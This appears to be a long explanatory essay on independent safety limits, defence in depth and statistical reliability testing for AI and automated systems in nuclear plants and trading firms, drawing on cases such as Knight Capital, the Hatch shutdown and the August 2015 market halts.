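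A nuclear plant can test its reviewers by inserting known errors into the model's recommendations. The reviewers would have to catch 59 in a row before the plant could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. That result would apply only to errors like the inserted ones.

A control room crew at a nuclear plant may have only minutes to diagnose a fault. That is often enough time to compare a few instruments but not to investigate every possible cause, so a wrong suggestion from the model can keep the crew from considering the actual cause. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee propose showing operators how trustworthy each diagnosis is, so they can judge when the model is wrong. One operator could also diagnose the fault from the instruments before seeing the model's diagnosis. Automatic shutdown can stop the chain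 reaction in the meantime, but the crew still has to keep the fuel cool.

Crews also need to practise handling wrong advice. During the Iraq war in 2003, operators of Patriot, a conventional automated air-defence missile system, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little emphasis on independent checks. In aviation, training with deliberate automation failures has reduced automation bias more than warnings alone, but has not eliminated it.

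People cannot review trades that take milliseconds, however well trained they are. If a program sends 500 orders a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press a stop button, the program will have sent 5,000 orders by then. Human supervision is therefore not enough, and Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has acknowledged that a person cannot realistically check every action of such a system.

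People can still decide which strategy to run, how much it may lose and whether to restart it after it stops. Staff at many trading firms had to make that last decision during the Flash Crash.

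## Automatic limits that do not depend on the model

A program that sends hundreds of orders a second needs a check that works just as fast. The check can be simple, such as a rule that blocks any order for more than 10,000 shares. Designers of such limits have to decide in advance what order size, order rate or reactor temperature is too high, but they don't have to foresee why a model might go wrong.

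Nuclear engineers arrange such checks in several independent layers so that no single failure leads to an accident, a principle called defence in depth. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the principle to remain valid for AI. They suggest pairing an AI system with the simplest technology that can keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm, because engineers can analyse how a simple device may fail. They also warn that in some uses of AI, no conventional system could step in effectively.

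### A reactor with a wrong power forecast

Suppose a reactor is running at 90% of its licensed power. An AI model wrongly forecasts that the fuel will stay well below its heat limits and recommends raising power to 115%. The recommendation goes straight to the control system, which commercial plants do not allow today. This example uses invented figures but typical layers of protection.

The first layer is a bounded output. A short, hand-written program replaces any request outside a permitted range with the nearest permitted value:

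allowed power = min(100%, max(50%, requested power)).

The program lowers 115% to 100%. If the safe level that day was 95%, the reactor still runs five percentage points too high, so the bound reduces the error but does not remove it.

If the bounding program fails, the control system still stops withdrawing control rods when power reaches its own limit of, say, 103%. If that fails too, the reactor protection system shuts the reactor down at 110%. If the reactor also loses water, it needs emergency cooling. In many boiling water reactors, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam starts automatically when the water level is low or the pressure in the surrounding containment is high, as an NRC record explains. If the fuel is damaged anyway, the containment should hold in most of the radioactive material.

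| Layer | What it relies on | What it may share with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded output | The AI's request and a fixed range | Computer and power supply |
| Control limits | Measured power and rod positions | Sensors and plant network |
| Reactor protection system | Measured values and fixed limits | Copies of some readings, but no software |
| Emergency cooling | Water level and containment pressure | Copies of some readings, but no software |
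| Containment | Steel, concrete and automatic valves | No software |

The protection system, emergency cooling and containment therefore don't depend on the AI's forecast, but they can depend on some of the same measurements as the forecast. Operators regularly adjust the neutron detectors to match the heat output they calculate from the feedwater flow. If that calculation is as far off as it was at Byron, a trip set at 110% will act when true power is about 112.9%.

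The later layers can also share inputs. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) describes a reactor trip after which the water level reached a set point that closed containment valves in several systems. The same water-level measurement can also start emergency cooling.

Developers can set bounds on a model's inputs too. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They suggested tight boundaries to keep the system from working outside the conditions it was trained on. For high-stakes decisions, they wanted fixed rules or physics models to confirm its output, and concluded that an explanation from the AI would not be enough. These conclusions are expert opinions, since the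 exercise did not test a real system.

### A wrong sell order

Now suppose a model wrongly forecasts that a $100 share will fall by 20%, and a trading program responds by trying to sell 500,000 shares at any price. The order could meet these limits:

1. **Pre-trade limits.** The firm's own software blocks orders that are too large or that would take the firm's total position past a set amount.
2. **Price collars.** The firm or the exchange refuses to trade too far from the current price, for example more than 5% below the best offer from a buyer.
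3. **Single-stock halts.** American exchanges reject trades outside a band around the share's recent price and pause trading in the share if it stays at the edge of the band.
4. **Market-wide circuit breakers.** A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close pauses trading in all American shares for 15 minutes.
5. **Margin.** The firm's broker or clearing house demands collateral, which limits the position that the firm can build.
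6. **Kill switches.** The firm or the exchange cancels all the program's waiting orders and blocks new ones.

The price bands prevent trades at abnormal prices, and the pauses accommodate what the SEC calls "more fundamental price moves". If a share really is worth 20% less, the exchange eventually has to let it trade at the new price.

Pre-trade limits are the closest equivalent to a reactor's fixed limits, because the software that enforces them only has to count shares and dollars. Trading halts depend on market prices, which the faulty program may be moving. Margin requirements are often the least independent of models, because lenders may use a model to estimate how much collateral they need.

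### After the stop

A reactor trip leads to a known and safer state. The fuel still needs cooling, but engineers can calculate how quickly its decay heat will decline, and they design the cooling for it. On 26 February 2026, operators tripped a reactor by hand at 1% power because equipment outside the reactor had not responded as expected. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026) says that all systems responded normally after the trip and the public was not affected. A cooling system was still removing decay heat.

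Nobody can calculate how many sellers will be waiting when a market reopens after a halt. A halt doesn't close positions or settle debts. If a fund owes its lender $4 million and one of its stocks is halted, it may sell another that is still trading, which moves the selling pressure there. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts.

A halt in one market can also lead to a halt in another. On the morning of 24 August 2015, Nadex, an American exchange for small short-term contracts, halted trading in contracts linked to US technology shares for about an hour. Nadex (2015) said it did so because the underlying markets had reached their own price limits.

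Trading halts can still help by giving buyers time to return, as the five-second pause in the 2010 crash apparently did. But a market cannot safely stay halted, so exchanges have to plan the reopening as carefully as the halt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The software did not use AI and made no forecasts. The SEC describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

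Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The failure took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. It did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a flag, an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
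4. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. After the opening, customers' orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted.
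6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then ran Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

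Senior staff saw the unwanted positions building in one account when the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. It raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

The most direct way to stop the losses would have been a check on orders leaving the router:

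shares already traded + shares in waiting orders ≤ shares the customer requested.

Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete. A separate program using this rule would have blocked the excess orders almost immediately, whatever was wrong inside the router.

A limit on the whole firm's positions would have been a good second layer of protection. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second, and a $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. With the $100 million limit, the loss would have been about $7 million if it had grown in proportion to the positions.

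The SEC found that Knight lacked both controls. The router had a price check, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. Knight already shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when their losses passed a limit.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 losses, according to the SEC (2013).

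Of the two missing limits, a limit on the size of orders or positions would work better against a wrong AI forecast. The other limit compares a broker's outgoing orders with what its customers requested, but a fund trading on its own forecast has no customer orders. If the fund's model outputs an order for 5 million shares when 50,000 would be sensible, a correctly working router would still send orders for 5 million, and only a size limit would stop them.

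### The Hatch shutdown

A drawback of automatic limits is that they sometimes stop a system when no accident is close. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. Unit 2 then went into an emergency shutdown for 48 hours, Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post. The update, which involved no AI, was meant to synchronise data between the business computer and a control system.

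Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant* quotes the Post as reporting that restarting the computer reset data on the control system, and that safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water. If so, the shutdown was a false alarm.

The plant's own notification, in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), contradicts this. The plant reported that it had lost feedwater and that the water level in the reactor vessel had actually fallen. The reactor tripped automatically when the level was 3 inches above the zero mark on the instruments. Two emergency systems started pumping in water when it reached 35 inches below zero. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, still about 90 inches above the fuel.

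The plant was still investigating the cause when it sent the notification. Plausibly, the reset data led the control system to cut off the feedwater, which would reconcile the accounts. In that case, the protection system correctly tripped the reactor, and the mistake was letting an office computer change data that the control system relied on.

Trips also put demands on other equipment. At Hatch, the flow from one emergency pump began to oscillate, and operators had to control it by hand. A 900-megawatt unit that is shut down for 48 hours also loses about $2.2 million in sales at a hypothetical price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

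Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring instruments to agree. Suppose a protection system has three independent channels, and on a given day each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false signal and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real problem.

| Rule for tripping | Chance of a false trip in a day | Chance of missing a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any one channel signals | about 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
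| At least two channels signal | about 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |
| All three channels signal | 1 in a billion | about 3 in 1,000 |

Requiring two signals instead of one cuts false trips a thousandfold but makes a missed problem about 3,000 times as likely. Many plants accept this kind of compromise because both errors are still unlikely. In practice, both would be more likely than these figures suggest if signals failed from a shared cause.

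### The halts of 24 August 2015

Share prices were already falling before the American market opened on Monday 24 August 2015. E-Mini futures fell to their limit of 5% below Friday's close, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) and a summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500, had fallen by 7.8% by 9:35 but was back above its opening price by 9:40.

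InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the price limits on individual securities caused 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. These halts affected 327 products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

Many of the halts delayed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% came when prices were rising from their lows. The limits applied to rises as well as falls, so they also stopped funds from returning quickly to sensible prices.

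The way trading resumed probably caused some of the repeated halts. NYSE Arca, the main exchange for these funds, reopened each one with an auction but limited how far the auction price could move. Suppose sellers wanted to sell 100,000 shares and buyers would take only 40,000 at a permitted price. The unsold 60,000 could then enter ordinary trading and push the price back to its limit. Dan Gray of the SEC's staff described this mechanism at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) and said more than half of the halts were repeats in the same securities.

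Some limits also started from the wrong price. If a security did not trade in its opening auction, the exchange used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund was worth $40, but the best buyer offered $38 and the only seller asked $62. The midpoint would be $50, so a band of 5% on either side would exclude every price below $47.50, including the fund's actual value. An SEC document says that the exchanges found such starting prices were often skewed, and that most halts were in securities without an opening trade. The exchanges changed the rule in July 2016.

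The market-wide circuit breaker had the opposite problem and never halted trading. It triggers when the official S&P 500 index falls by 7%, but the index took prices only from each share's main exchange. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and the index used Friday's closing prices for them until they did. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, although the securities held by SPY had fallen by 8% at live prices. The 7% limit does not depend on any trader's forecast, but it can still fail when the index is inaccurate.

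A halt at 7% might not have helped. It would have lasted 15 minutes, and SPY began to recover without one, regaining about a third of its fall by 9:40.

It is also hard to tell how much harm the single-security halts did. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that follow the S&P 500. In SPY and a Vanguard fund, the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. Between two halts in the third fund, IVV, the gap reached more than 250 times its average. The halts may have driven away firms that normally quote prices. But IVV's prices had also moved far from the index, so bad trading may have caused the halts.

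When trading in a fund halted, trading in options on it (contracts to buy or sell the fund at a set price) halted too. Even excluding the halts, those options spent longer without firm prices than options on funds that never halted. The analysis was exploratory and did not establish whether the halts caused this.

Exchanges later required every trading venue to wait for a halted security's main exchange to reopen it before resuming trading, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017). This should prevent disorderly trading elsewhere before there is a reliable price, but it also means that a fault in the main exchange's reopening system would keep the security halted everywhere.

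### How errors get past a limit

A slow error can do great harm without triggering an automatic limit. Suppose an exchange rejects trades more than 5% below a share's average price over the past five minutes. A faulty program sells steadily, and the price falls by $1 a minute from $100. When the price reaches $70, the five-minute average is about $72.50, so the price is only 3.4% below the average. The share has lost 30% in half an hour, but the exchange has not rejected any trades because the average has fallen along with the price. A second limit based on the previous day's closing price would catch this, but it would also stop trading when real news justified the fall.

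A reactor can have the same kind of problem if its designers limit each change in power but not the total, because ten increases of one percentage point raise power as much as a single increase of ten. A fixed limit on total power prevents this, but a wrong forecast can also lead engineers to arrange the fuel so that one part of the core runs too hot while total power stays at 100%. It is even harder to protect maintenance with automatic limits. If a model repeatedly recommends postponing work on a pump for another month, no protection system will trip until the pump fails or its readings change.

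A limit also gives little protection if it depends on the model's estimates. Suppose a bank allows any position with an estimated one-day loss of no more than $10 million. Its model estimates that an investment could lose 2% in a day, so traders may hold $500 million of it. If the right figure is 4%, they could lose $20 million without breaking the limit. A separate cap of $300 million, fixed regardless of the model's estimates, would keep that loss to $12 million. Managers would also have to keep the cap in place, unlike those at JPMorgan who raised limits after traders broke them.

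A limit based on a model's loss estimates can also force traders to sell when prices are already falling. After a calm year, the model may estimate small losses, so the limit allows larger positions. When prices start to fall, the estimates rise and the limit tightens. A fixed cap avoids this, but it may be needlessly strict in calm markets.

Operators may also use a better model to justify running closer to a limit. Suppose engineers keep a reactor's expected fuel heat 10% below its permitted maximum. If their forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, the heat will exceed the maximum in about one case in 2,300. A new AI model appears to halve the errors, so the engineers cut the margin to 5%. The risk stays the same if the model is as good as it seems, but if its errors in use are no smaller than the old ones, the heat will exceed the maximum in about one case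 in 21.

In an exercise described in Nuclear News, experts considered AI that could justify operating a plant closer to its limits. In response, they stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers. A utility could also reduce the margin in small steps and compare the forecasts with measurements at each step, but most of the measurements would still come from normal operation, where forecasts are usually easiest.

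## Showing that failures are rare enough

A utility that reduces a safety margin because a new model looks more accurate is relying on a measured error rate. Good test scores are weak evidence that failures are very rare. A model that fails once in every 220 cases has about a 1% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Even a model that scores 99.9% fails once in 1,000 cases, which is ten times too often if the requirement is one in 10,000.

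### Counting trials without a failure

Engineers rate a protective system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is called on. Call this probability *p*. If trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true probability is below *p*, engineers need a run of successes so long that a system as bad as *p* would have no more than a 1 − *C* chance of producing it:

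(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative.

| Claim: fails less than once in | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 299 | 459 |
| 1,000 demands | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10,000 demands | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 100,000 demands | 299,572 | 460,515 |

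Each tenfold improvement in the claim takes ten times as many trials.

A system has to be much better than required to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of one in 20,000 demands comfortably meets the one-in-10,000 requirement, but has only a 10% chance of getting through 46,050 trials without a failure. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 63% chance.

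British nuclear engineers use this method on conventional software. At the Dungeness B plant, they ran 395 random tests on a data processing and control system without a failure, which was enough to claim fewer than one failure in 100 demands with 98% confidence. EDF Energy (2024) treats statistical testing as one way to build confidence independently of the manufacturer. The operator or its agent tests the product for its intended use, while a separate assessment examines how the manufacturer developed it.

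### Littlewood and Strigini's limits

Some requirements are too strict for any feasible test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered aircraft equipment that must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If the observer has no useful prior belief and a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

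*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to be tested for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold after nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need to test the repaired program further before they can trust it.

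A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. If a method has succeeded in all *n* past projects and the observer started with no other information, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimate is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target. Combining this record with a long test would raise confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

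Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers could not know they had built such reliable software until it had been used for a very long time. They did not argue that building it is impossible. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also rejected the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software. A protection system with a few lines of code and an air traffic control network allow very different kinds of evidence.

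### What Sizewell B had to show

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, put these limits into practice. Its primary protection system runs the same conventional software on four channels, and its secondary system is hard-wired, with no software. Neither uses AI. According to a 1991 ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, inspectors would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

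The two systems were allowed to fail together no more than once in ten million demands. The software-based primary system was allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, and the secondary system one in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives the rate at which both fail, one in ten million, only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the primary's failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary, both would fail together about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times too often. *The reliability of the Sizewell \`B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that shared causes of failure, not random faults in parts, limited the reliability that could be claimed for each system.

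*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme that tested a representative set of the primary equipment on a purpose-built rig. An average test took about five minutes. At that pace, running continuously, the 4,603 trials needed to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take 16 days, the 46,050 for one in 10,000 would take 160 days, and testing to one in ten million would take about 438 years.

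British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the study group of Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) similarly concluded that the reliability anyone could demonstrate for software was "quite modest" and that safety cases should not require more. A modest target was enough at Sizewell B because the plant had a second system of a completely different kind.

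According to Littlewood and Strigini, the designers of a newer reactor, the UK EPR, set a stricter target of no more than one failure in a billion demands for its proposed protection system. The British regulator ONR required them to justify revised reliability figures and to show that an added backup was different enough from the computer-based systems.

### Why learned models are harder to test

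The formula applies to machine-learned models as well as to conventional software, but its assumptions are harder to meet. One is that the trials resemble real demands and occur in realistic proportions. Suppose a model passes all 46,050 trials, but 1% of real demands are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on one in 20 of those. The missing cases alone produce five failures in 10,000 demands, five times the permitted rate. Developers of accident models are especially likely to miss such cases because they have to generate most of their test demands with simulators, which also have errors.

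The trials must also be independent. A sensor that takes one reading a second supplies 46,050 readings in under 13 hours, but if the plant runs steadily throughout, they may amount to little more than one trial.

Someone must also be able to tell whether each answer was right. Engineers can calculate when a conventional protection system should trip. But if a model predicts that a pump will fail in three months, staff may have to wait three months to learn whether it was right, and if they replace the pump, they may never find out. If the checking procedure misses half of all failures, 46,050 apparent successes support only the weaker claim of one failure in 5,000.

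Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. REF 2021, a British assessment of university research, describes work from 2001 to 2004 on designing statistical tests that meet both a reliability target and a coverage target. Coverage is much less informative for a typical neural network, which performs nearly the same calculations on every input, so one test may run all its code without showing how the network behaves on other inputs.

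Testing has to start again after retraining, because the earlier successes came from a different model. A plant that retrained monthly but needed 160 days to test each version would never finish testing one before replacing it. Testers could run trials in parallel, but only if they had enough realistic demands. They could also argue that some of the old evidence still applies because the two models are so similar, but they would need evidence for that too. As the accident surrogates showed, even models with the same design and training data can fail at different rates.

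Freezing the model solves only this last problem. Pumps wear, sensors age and operators change the fuel, so a trial from two years ago may no longer represent today's demands. Old trials then have to be dropped or given less weight.

### No accepted figure for AI

In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators stated that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They added that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety.

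Taken literally, the first statement is too strong. If a fixed model sorts thousands of similar photographs of pump parts a week, engineers can test it on a random sample and estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. The statement is much more convincing for the cases that matter most to a regulator, where the system is rarely called on to act and nobody knows the true mix of situations it will have to handle.

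Work since 2024 does not appear to have changed this. Researchers tested conformal prediction on nuclear data in 2026, but its guarantee holds only on average and for familiar kinds of cases. A 99.99% interval would also need at least 9,999 calibration cases. The guarantee covers only the size of a prediction error, so engineers would still have to work out how often such an error makes the plant's protection fail.

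Other software has this problem too. ONR says in its inspection guidance that computer-based safety systems are inherently complex and do not suit traditional methods of reliability assessment. A research report for ONR found a lack of guidance on estimating software failure rates for plant risk models. Analysts who enter a cautious guess may make software look like the plant's main risk, while an optimistic guess can hide a real risk.

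### Basel's traffic lights

Banks get many more trials than reactor operators because every trading day tests their forecast of possible losses, the one-day value at risk (VaR). At 99% confidence, losses should exceed the VaR on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors call such a day an exception.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses a traffic-light test that counts exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. More exceptions generally mean the bank must hold more capital, and a model in the red zone is presumed to be wrong.

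If exceptions are independent and each day has probability *q* of producing one, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

[250! / (*k*! × (250 − *k*)!)] × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding these chances within each zone gives the following results. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast.

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
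| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model with only 97% coverage, which produces three times as many exceptions as it should, still gets a green result in about 13% of years. Supervisors cannot reduce both errors by moving the boundary between green and yellow, because a lower boundary would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones.

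In a longer test, with 1,000 trading days and a boundary at 19 exceptions, each error would have a probability of only about 1%. But the market or the model is likely to change over those four years. If a bank retrains its model every month, even the one-year record covers 12 versions.

The test is better at catching large errors. If losses follow a bell curve and a model reports half the correct VaR, the bank should expect about 31 exceptions in a year instead of 2.5, and supervisors would see the problem within months.

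Like VaR itself, the count of exceptions does not measure the size of the largest losses, and the calculation assumes that exceptions do not cluster. A bank whose model fails on four consecutive days of panic stays in the green zone if it has no exceptions on the other 246 days, even though those four losses could bankrupt it. Limits that are exceeded more rarely also take much longer to check. By the earlier formula, it would take 4,603 trading days without an exception, or more than 18 years, to show with 99% confidence that losses exceed a limit on fewer than one day in 1,000.

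Under the Basel Committee's revised market-risk rules, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The rules still include the test that compares losses with 99% VaR over 250 days, and they add separate tests for individual trading desks.

### Simulation, proof and prior evidence

Simulation has made it much easier to run enough trials. If a trial takes a tenth of a second, a computer can complete 46,050 in 77 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computing has made very large tests feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results then become more important. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator fails to reveal a weakness that makes a model fail once in 100 real demands. That doubt adds one in 10,000 to the expected probability of failure, and more runs of the same simulator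 cannot reduce it.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of trials. Engineers can prove that a short program never requests more than 100% power, whatever the AI outputs. They can also prove some properties of a neural network, for example that its output stays within a range for certain inputs. They cannot prove in this way that its forecast is right, because nobody can write down the correct forecast for every input in advance. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the real one. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

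Bayesians reply that engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. Suppose they are 90% sure that a simple program has no faults, and believe that if it does have one, it will fail once in 1,000 demands. Its expected probability of failure is then one in 10,000 before any testing. After 4,603 trials without a failure, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.1%, and the expected probability of failure falls to about one in 900,000. This result depends heavily on the prior belief, which therefore needs good evidence of its own. The test could also miss a fault that causes failures much less often.

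This argument works best for programs simple enough to be perfect. It is of little use for a learned model that makes errors in tests, because its developers know it is not perfect. The developers can still use evidence from earlier models as a prior, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are, and so to decide how much one product's record should count towards the next.

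### Relying on a simpler backup

The most practical approach is to require much less reliability from the AI. If a simpler backup can prevent the same accident, the safety case might only need to show that the AI fails on at most one demand in ten. Supporting that claim with 99% confidence takes only 44 trials without a failure. If the backup fails on one in 1,000 of the demands that the AI gets wrong, the two together would fail on at most one demand in 10,000.

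Testing the AI and its backup together takes as many trials as testing a single system with the same target failure rate. The backup matters only on demands where the AI has failed, and those may be unusually hard. An AI that fails one time in ten would fail on about 4,600 of 46,050 random trials, which is just enough to support a claim that the backup fails no more than one time in 1,000 on such demands.

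The advantage comes from what engineers can learn about the backup without trials. They can check that it uses different sensors from the AI. They can also trace every connection in a simple hard-wired circuit, work out how each part could fail and use records of the same parts from other plants. This part-by-part analysis isn't practical for the millions of internal numbers in a large neural network.

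A trading firm can use a simple program to enforce a fixed cap on its positions, and it can test that program on tens of thousands of orders in minutes. The firm can enforce the cap without knowing how often its forecasting model is wrong, but a large enough fall in price could still cause a serious loss.

Some uses of AI have no such backup. If a model wrongly advises a plant to postpone maintenance on the backup's relays, the backup may fail when the plant needs it. The safety case would then depend on the model's error rate, unless engineers inspected the relays on a fixed schedule regardless of the model's advice.

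## Nuclear rules and standards for AI

Nuclear regulators have written very few rules specifically for AI. They mostly apply their existing rules for conventional software and equipment, which are stricter when a failure would have more serious consequences. A plant can adopt an AI document search much as any other company would, but it would need far more evidence before letting AI trigger an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

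### Classifying a plant function

Engineers classify a system's function before they consider its technology. The international standard IEC 61226 has three categories for instrumentation and control functions that matter to safety. Category A functions, such as rapidly shutting down the reactor, have a leading role in preventing or limiting serious accidents. Category B functions support those in category A, and category C functions contribute less directly. IEC 60880 covers software for category A, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C.

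American nuclear plants classify equipment as safety related, important to safety, or nonsafety, as Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Regulators can also rank equipment by how much its failure would raise the estimated frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactive material.

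AI needs a digital platform, so it must meet the requirements for the plant's instruments and controls. AI has no class of its own, and the requirements depend on its function. When Muhlheim and colleagues wrote their report, plants used AI only for nonsafety work.

Adding AI can also change the safety class of older equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) gives the example of a sensor that becomes an input to an AI system with safety significance. If the system's performance depends on that sensor, the plant should reassess the sensor's class. A cheap thermometer once used only by the maintenance department might then need the quality checks and backup power of safety equipment.

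American regulators also consider how much the AI does on its own. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out levels from 0, where a plant uses no AI, to 4, where AI operates the plant without people. Higher levels may bring closer scrutiny. At level 1, AI helps with work that would not affect plant safety. At level 2, its recommendations could affect safety, but a person checks them and carries them out.

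### What safety software has to prove

IEC 61513 sets general requirements for instrumentation and control systems important to safety. IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for digital devices in safety systems. Standards for safety software generally require a written statement of what the program must do, a traceable link from each requirement to the code and tests, verification that the code is correct, and checks by people who did not write it. Developers must also control later changes.

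A neural network, which calculates its output from many learned internal numbers, can meet some of these requirements better than others.

| Practice | A conventional trip program | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Trip if pressure exceeds the limit" covers every case | Engineers can set a maximum error, but cannot write down the right answer for every input |
| Traceability | Each part of the code serves a written requirement | Engineers can trace the training data and settings, but not the purpose of each internal number |
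| Verification | Reviewers can read the code and test each path through it | Testers can measure errors and prove some limits on the output, but learn little from reading the numbers |
| Independence | A separate team checks the program | A separate team can test the network, but may have to use the same scarce accident data |
| Change control | Engineers can often work out which parts a small edit affects | Retraining can change every internal number |

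Very small networks are an exception because engineers can check every possible combination of inputs. If a network has three inputs, each rounded to one of 100 values, there are a million combinations. If a trusted physics program takes one second to calculate the right answer for each, a computer can check all the network's outputs in about 12 days. Engineers could also replace the network with a table of its answers. With 30 inputs there would be 10⁶⁰ combinations, and no computer could check them all.

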